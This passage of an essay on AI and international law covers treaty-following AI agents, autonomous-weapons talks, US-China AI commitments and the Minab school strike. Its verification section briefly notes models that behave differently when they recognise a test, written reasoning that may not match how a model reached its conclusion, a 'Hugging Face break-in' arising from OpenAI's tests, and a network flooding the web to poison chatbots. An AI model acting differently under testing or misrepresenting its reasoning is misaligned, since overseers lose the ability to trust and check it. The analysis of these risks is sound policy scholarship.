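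Under the proposed remedy, states would agree on a treaty text and build their AI agents to follow it. The agents would carry out their government's instructions except where a goal, or a step towards it, would breach the treaty. If two states agreed not to attack each other's power grids, for example, an agent would refuse an official's order to shut down the other state's grid. An order to gather intelligence on energy supplies might be lawful, but the agent's plan could include a step that breaches the treaty, such as planting code in a grid's control system.

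Before taking that step, the agent would look for treaty provisions it might breach and work through the plausible readings of each. If the text was unclear, it could consult other rules of international law or the rulings of a tribunal set up by the treaty. It would then estimate how likely the step was to breach the treaty and compare that with the level of legal risk the treaty allowed. If the risk was too high, it would refuse and look for another way to reach the goal.

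This is mainly automation, because states would still write the rules and machines would apply them. But *Treaty-Following AI* also describes the treaty as an "infrastructural" constraint on the agents, which would have no legal duties of their own. For an official who wants to break the treaty, that is closer to Lessig's architecture, because the AI agent will not carry out the violation. States could also give their agents a text that did not legally bind the states, and the agents would still follow it as strict law.

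#### Checking the other side's agents

Limits on weapons are hard to verify without inspections that expose military secrets. Treaty-following agents are supposed to ease this problem, because inspectors would have to confirm that a state's agents follow the treaty, and still do after each update, rather than watch every order its government gives.

*Treaty-Following AI* suggests several ways to verify that AI agents follow treaties. Inspectors could check that the model running in a data centre was identical to an approved version, and that nobody had tampered with its training data. They could measure energy use to detect computation that did not appear in the agent's written reasoning. Agents might also have to connect regularly to a certified server, which would compare random samples of their legal judgments with those of an independent AI system. States would still need to look for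 hidden data centres and for agents that a government ran through private companies.

A state that accepted all this would let a rival help certify software used by its armed forces and intelligence services. That might be less intrusive than having every order watched, but it is still a lot to ask, and states would probably resist the most revealing checks most strongly.

#### What would have to work

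The agents would need to interpret treaties reliably. In 2025 researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in the Jessup competition, a contest in which law students argue an imaginary international case. The entries received average to superior scores, some nearly full marks, but the judges found their substantive legal analysis weak. Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found a more serious problem when they questioned AI models about customary international law, which arises from what states do and accept as law. The models described the correct method for identifying it but did not follow it, relying on sources such as reports by non-profit groups instead of evidence from states.

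An agent's written reasoning may therefore be a poor guide to how it reached its conclusion. *Treaty-Following AI* considers a pragmatic answer, in which states could test agents on many cases until both sides accepted the results. Nobody can read a human judge's mind either, but people have reason to think that a judge understands legal concepts much as the drafters did, and less reason to think this of a machine. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test. The Hugging Face break-in, which began in OpenAI's own tests, is another reason for caution.

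States might also try to corrupt the material that agents rely on. A pro-Russian network of websites called Pravda has published up to 10,000 articles a day, probably to influence AI models. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated false narratives at least 33% of the time. A government could use the same technique to plant false evidence of how states interpret a treaty. The parties could reduce this risk by having agents consult only authenticated records.

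The legal conditions look easier to meet. If an agent broke the treaty anyway, its state should be responsible, but current law leaves this unclear. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes treating an agent's conduct as the state's own under the existing rules on state responsibility, because the state directs the agent and supplies its computing power. It rejects making agents legal persons under international law, since that would separate them from the governments that use them. The UN's International Law Commission has written that an act of a state must involve some human action or omission, but the paper argues that a human decision to deploy or instruct the agent would be enough. States could settle the question by accepting responsibility in the treaty itself. This would also stop an agent from reasoning that the treaty did not apply to it because it was neither a party nor an official.

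States would also have to agree on how agents should interpret ambiguous terms. Each government would probably want its agents to choose any defensible interpretation that favoured it, so different states' agents might act on different interpretations of the same rule. A tribunal could reduce the disagreement by ruling on disputes, and on hypothetical cases before they arise, which would leave the final decision to human judges.

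#### Has the forecast changed?

The proposal partly fits what Maas wrote in 2019. He had already allowed that AI might help with compliance, and *Treaty-Following AI* largely leaves aside machines that negotiate or draft treaties. But its agents would interpret the law themselves, perhaps hundreds of thousands of times a year each, and mostly without a human lawyer seeing the question. That would automate a substantial part of international law. The paper judges the agents of 2025 too unreliable for the task but considers it very plausible that capable ones will arrive in the near to medium term. This is a more optimistic view of the technology than Maas took in 2019.

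The proposal is more cautious about politics. It focuses on giving willing states a better way to keep their promises, because making states more willing to commit is difficult. A government that does not want AI to limit its freedom of action could refuse to sign, or sign and secretly run other agents that do not follow the treaty.

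## Does AI wear down international law and arms control?

A treaty can survive one government's refusal to accept limits on its AI. But if the most powerful governments all refuse, or attempts to write new rules keep failing, the law may lose its ability to restrict AI. Liu and colleagues call this legal destruction, and distinguish a milder form, erosion, from a more fundamental one, decline.

### Erosion and decline

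In *erosion*, people agree that the law needs reform, but the reforms fail or are too weak to matter. Lawmakers can in principle solve any problem they can put into words. For example, if an AI agent is neither a person nor an object, a legislature can invent a third category. But Liu and colleagues argue that precedent, comparisons with older technologies and the public's understanding of familiar concepts limit the options lawmakers consider. Politics limits them further when a technology benefits some groups much more than others.

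Erosion can also happen through gradual retreat, in a scenario that Roger Brownsword suggested to Liu and colleagues. After a public scare, lawmakers ban a technology. Many people ignore the ban, so lawmakers relax it in stages until the law allows almost everything people were already doing. Liu and colleagues compare this to the American prohibition of alcohol. But repealing an unpopular ban may be what a responsive legislature should do, in which case it is hard to say why the repeal counts as erosion rather than legal development.

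*Decline* weakens the authority of law in general, because more people can evade or contest it. Encryption hides messages from the state, and printed patterns can hide people from automated surveillance cameras. Forged video may help groups dispute a government's account of events. Liu and colleagues call this outcome speculative and concede that new technology has more often strengthened states than their opponents. Governments extended their reach to the internet, although people had thought in its early days that they couldn't. The police use of AI described earlier also suggests that states will gain more than they lose.

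Erosion is easier to find, especially between states, where no legislature can outvote a government that objects.

### Maas's argument about international regimes

In *International Law Does Not Compute*, Maas accepted that states could in principle deal with many of AI's challenges by developing the law. He doubted that they would manage it in some important areas. His argument can be set out as two premises and a conclusion:

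1. AI opens gaps in international law that states will find hard to patch, for both technical and political reasons.
2. AI offers strategic capabilities that weaken powerful states' reasons to take full part in international regimes or to comply with them.
3. Some of these regimes therefore risk becoming obsolete.

The conclusion is only that particular regimes face "some risk", but it still depends on a further assumption, that a regime cannot do its job without the powerful states. The United States, Russia and China never joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, but most other countries did, and they destroyed tens of millions of mines. By contrast, a treaty governing AI that could find nuclear submarines would be nearly useless without the states that have such submarines or hunt them.

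The premise about incentives is also uncertain. A state that expects to lose a race in military AI has a stronger reason to want limits, and a state that is ahead might accept them to keep its lead. Agreement on limits depends on whether rivals think they would be safer if everyone held back, and whether they could trust each other to do it. Chatham House (2026) concludes that geopolitical rivals "cannot trust mutual constraints on military capabilities". It thinks rapid progress on global AI governance may become politically feasible only when the consequences of inaction grow too severe.

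### Why some technologies resist regulation

The legal scholar Sean Watts distinguishes weapons that tolerate regulation from weapons that resist it. Several features put AI closer to the resistant end.

The most basic problem for arms control is defining what to ban. Armed forces have long used mines and missile defences that fire without a fresh human decision, so a ban on "autonomous weapons" could cover too much or, with enough exceptions, almost nothing. Verifying compliance is even harder. An inspector can count missiles, but a software update may allow a drone that needed a human operator's approval one day to choose its own targets the next. After an attack, investigators may be unable to attribute it to a state, or to tell whether a person or a machine chose the target.

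AI software is also easy to copy. Matthew Scherer argued that people could develop AI with little visible infrastructure, in scattered places, from components made separately, and in ways that outsiders could not inspect. His point about infrastructure is now weaker for the most capable models, which companies train in enormous data centres, but it still holds for the much smaller programs that can run on a drone.

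Regulators also face a timing problem called the *Collingridge dilemma*, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, regulators can still change how it develops, but they can't foresee its effects on society. By the time they discover the harm, people have built so much around the technology that controlling it is very difficult. Liu and colleagues use the dilemma to explain why a legal system may recognise a disruption too late. Early on, regulators can't say clearly what the problem is, and later they face companies and officials with a stake in keeping things as they are.

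### Submarines and cyberweapons

Submarine warfare shows that a rule can fail even when it is clear. The law of naval warfare required a warship to bring a merchant ship's crew and passengers to safety before sinking it. A submarine had no room for these people, and it lost its main protection when it surfaced. Germany disregarded the rule in the First World War. In the London Protocol of 1936, states nevertheless confirmed that submarines had to follow it too, and Germany agreed.

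Within a few years the rule had collapsed in practice. Germany sank merchant ships without warning, and the United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. After the war, the Nuremberg judges found that Admiral Karl Dönitz had breached the Protocol, but they did not base his sentence on those breaches, partly because of the British and American navies' own conduct.

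This case supports Maas's premise about incentives more than his premise about gaps. States had already applied the old rule to the new technology, and they broke it because obeying would have meant giving up a major military advantage. The same governments abandoned other restraints during the war, including limits on bombing cities, so submarines were not the only cause of the breakdown. States never repealed the Protocol, so the rule weakened but did not disappear.

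States have not agreed on a dedicated treaty for cyberweapons. Liu and colleagues treat this as a clear example of erosion, since many commentators have called for a global agreement and governments know about the problem. They cite Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan, who argued that traditional arms control would work poorly in cyberspace because attacks are hard to attribute and compliance is hard to monitor. But Liu and colleagues think political deadlock is the more important obstacle.

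The lack of a cyberweapons treaty probably does not count as erosion, because there was no existing regime to wear down. States also have some law to apply. International Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026) notes that the Tallinn Manual 2.0, a widely cited expert study, extends the existing rules on the use of force to cyber operations. One of the manual's main factors is how directly an operation led to the harm. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a convention on cybercrime, so states can reach agreements about cyberspace when those agreements concern criminals rather than their own armed forces.

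Liu and colleagues anticipate a related objection, that a political deadlock disrupts governance more than it disrupts law. They reply that if law can't deal with a visible problem, people will lose respect for existing legal instruments. That is plausible, but they offer no evidence that it has happened with cyberweapons.

### The talks on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons are a better test of the 2019 argument, because states have spent more than a decade trying to agree on rules for them. Talks began in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. States set up a group of government experts in 2016 and endorsed eleven non-binding principles in 2019. In 2023 they asked the experts to "consider and formulate" elements of an agreement and to report to a review conference in November 2026. They did not decide whether the agreement would be binding.

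Before that conference, Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed that states start negotiating a protocol. By midweek, 98 states supported a legally binding agreement, according to *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* by Stop Killer Robots, an international campaign for a treaty. Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed. The Convention's members decide by consensus, so any one of them could block the proposal.

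*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposed text shrank. By Thursday evening, delegates had put every operative part in square brackets, which mark wording still in dispute. One suggested alternative to "negotiate" was "consider and formulate", the phrase from the experts' old mandate. On Friday, the proposed "protocol" became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, a draft still included a commitment to negotiate an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to those words too, and they had been removed by half past three.

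States agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028 but left its legal status open. Løvold, of the pro-treaty group Lex International, calls the outcome a setback. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could take a more pessimistic view, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). One diplomat told reporters that a protocol at least remained possible.

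The outcome fits Maas's argument fairly well. States failed to fill a gap that most of them had recognised, and The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that the countries reluctant to accept binding rules were those with the technology. The objections Løvold described were largely about whether to make a commitment at all, which suggests states could have agreed on a definition if the major military powers had wanted one.

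The talks also show a limit of the Collingridge dilemma, because diplomats identified the problem while autonomous weapons were still rare. Activists say that drones able to strike on their own have been used in a few conflict zones, but ABC News reports that armed forces have not yet deployed them widely. States therefore had the foresight that Collingridge thought regulators would lack, and still did not act. If armed forces come to depend on these weapons before 2028, states will face the other half of the dilemma, which is that a technology is hard to control once it is entrenched.

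This is weaker evidence that a regime is becoming obsolete. The Convention's five existing protocols remain in force, and most governments accept that the law of war already covers AI, as the Lieber Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2025) confirms. Supporters of a treaty could also negotiate one outside the Convention, as campaigners and willing governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, after talks under the Convention had disappointed them. Such a treaty would avoid the veto, but the countries that used the veto probably wouldn't join.

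### What the United States and China have agreed

The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, have also discussed limits directly. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping returned to the subject in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found in *US,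 China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement.

In the unwritten promise, "involved" could mean that an officer approves each target, or only that someone switched the system on. Without an agreed text, neither government can easily accuse the other of breaking its word. The promise may still be useful if it leads to a written one. In November 2024 the White House published a narrower commitment by Xi Jinping and Joe Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The talks count against a simple version of Maas's argument, since both powers evidently see some benefit in limits, but so far they have accepted very little that would restrict their armed forces.

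### The Minab school strike

Maas's argument also covers states' compliance with rules they have already accepted. In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, Maven, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports that cite US officials and blame the school strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November.

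Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly used Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know whether Claude had played any part in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026).

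The law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to check that a target is military. If the press reports are right, US forces may have broken this rule, but a breach alone does not wear a rule away. States have bombed schools by mistake without AI, and old intelligence could mislead a human planner just as badly.

The pace of the campaign is more relevant to the erosion of international law. A thousand targets in a day is about one every minute and a half. Many people can check targets at once, so the figure doesn't prove that the checks were superficial. But if armed forces routinely select targets faster than their staff can examine them, the duty to verify could become a formality even while every government claims to respect it. To find out whether verification was a formality at Minab, investigators would need to know who reviewed the target, for how long, and what the system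 showed them, and none of the competing accounts settles that.

### Other reasons why treaties fail

Several European states have recently left arms control treaties for reasons that have little to do with AI. Lithuania left the treaty on cluster munitions in March 2025. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania then left the landmine treaty in December, followed by Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. These governments wanted the weapons back because they feared a Russian attack. Landmines are an old and simple technology, so no new invention had made the landmine treaty out of date.

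New START, the last treaty limiting the US and Russian long-range nuclear arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. It allowed only one extension, which the two countries had used in 2021. Russia had suspended its participation in 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. AI did not end New START, but it might make a successor harder to negotiate if either side came to fear that the other could use it to find hidden weapons.

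Faude and Karlsrud (2025), in *The Institutional Dynamics of Global Governance in Hard Times*, also attribute the broader crisis in global governance to political developments, including the changing distribution of power between states and the rise of nationalism. These developments could explain much of what happened in Geneva without any special role for AI. Russia has often used the consensus rule to obstruct disarmament talks, and the United States has stayed out of weapons treaties unrelated to computers.

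These causes are consistent with Maas's argument, because he expected political features to make the gaps hard to patch. How much AI adds is hard to work out. One sign that it adds something would be governments that usually support arms control making an exception for military AI. There was little sign of this at the talks in Geneva, where a clear majority of states backed a binding treaty.

### Limits that held

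Some weapons treaties have lasted, including a 1995 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons that bans lasers designed to blind people permanently. States adopted it under the same consensus rule that blocked the proposal on autonomous weapons in 2026, so the rule alone can't explain that failure. The ban was narrow and let armed forces keep using lasers to measure distances and guide weapons. No major army depended on blinding lasers, and armies lost little by giving them up.

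The Chemical Weapons Convention faced a problem closer to AI's, because industry needs many chemicals that can also kill. Its drafters defined a chemical weapon largely by its intended purpose, so the treaty covers new poisons without banning ordinary chemistry. By 2023 its members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles. Syria's chemical attacks show that the ban can be broken, but most states still treat such attacks as crimes. A definition based on purpose might also help with AI, although a computer program would be much harder to inspect than a chemical plant.

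### Prediction and power

Liu and colleagues admit that their model does not identify which conditions favour one outcome over another. They presume that the outcome depends on how a technology's characteristics interact with those of the legal system, and leave the details to later work. This is a serious limitation, because almost any result can be described after the fact as development, displacement or destruction.

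Maas's earlier argument offers a partial answer. It implies that a regime is in most danger when its gaps are hard to patch and the new capability gives powerful states a large advantage. The historical cases suggest that the advantage matters more. The submarine rule failed even though it was clear, while the ban on chemical weapons mostly held despite the difficulty of separating weapons from industry. But these are only a few cases, and knowing whether states gave up a weapon may bias our judgment of its military value.

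Nuclear weapons are the hardest case for this reading to explain. They offered a greater advantage than any other weapon, yet the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on them for decades, because each could destroy the other and neither could expect to win an unlimited race. A large advantage can therefore encourage arms control when rivals share the danger. To predict whether this will happen with AI, Maas would need to say when states will see AI as a shared danger and when as a way to get ahead.

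Rayón-Viña similarly complains that Maas's 2025 book says too little about power and incentives. The criticism is not entirely fair to Maas's work as a whole. In *International Law Does Not Compute*, he had already argued that technology changes law indirectly by shifting incentives, and he made the interests of powerful states central to his conclusion. But he discussed those interests in general terms, and did not explain why Russia would resist even the word "negotiate", or how the companies that supply military AI affect what governments will accept.

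In the abstract of his book *Architectures of Global AI Governance*, Maas calls the governance of AI "a human choice" to reject the idea that technology's course is fixed. In Geneva, a handful of states blocked binding rules that about 100 others supported.
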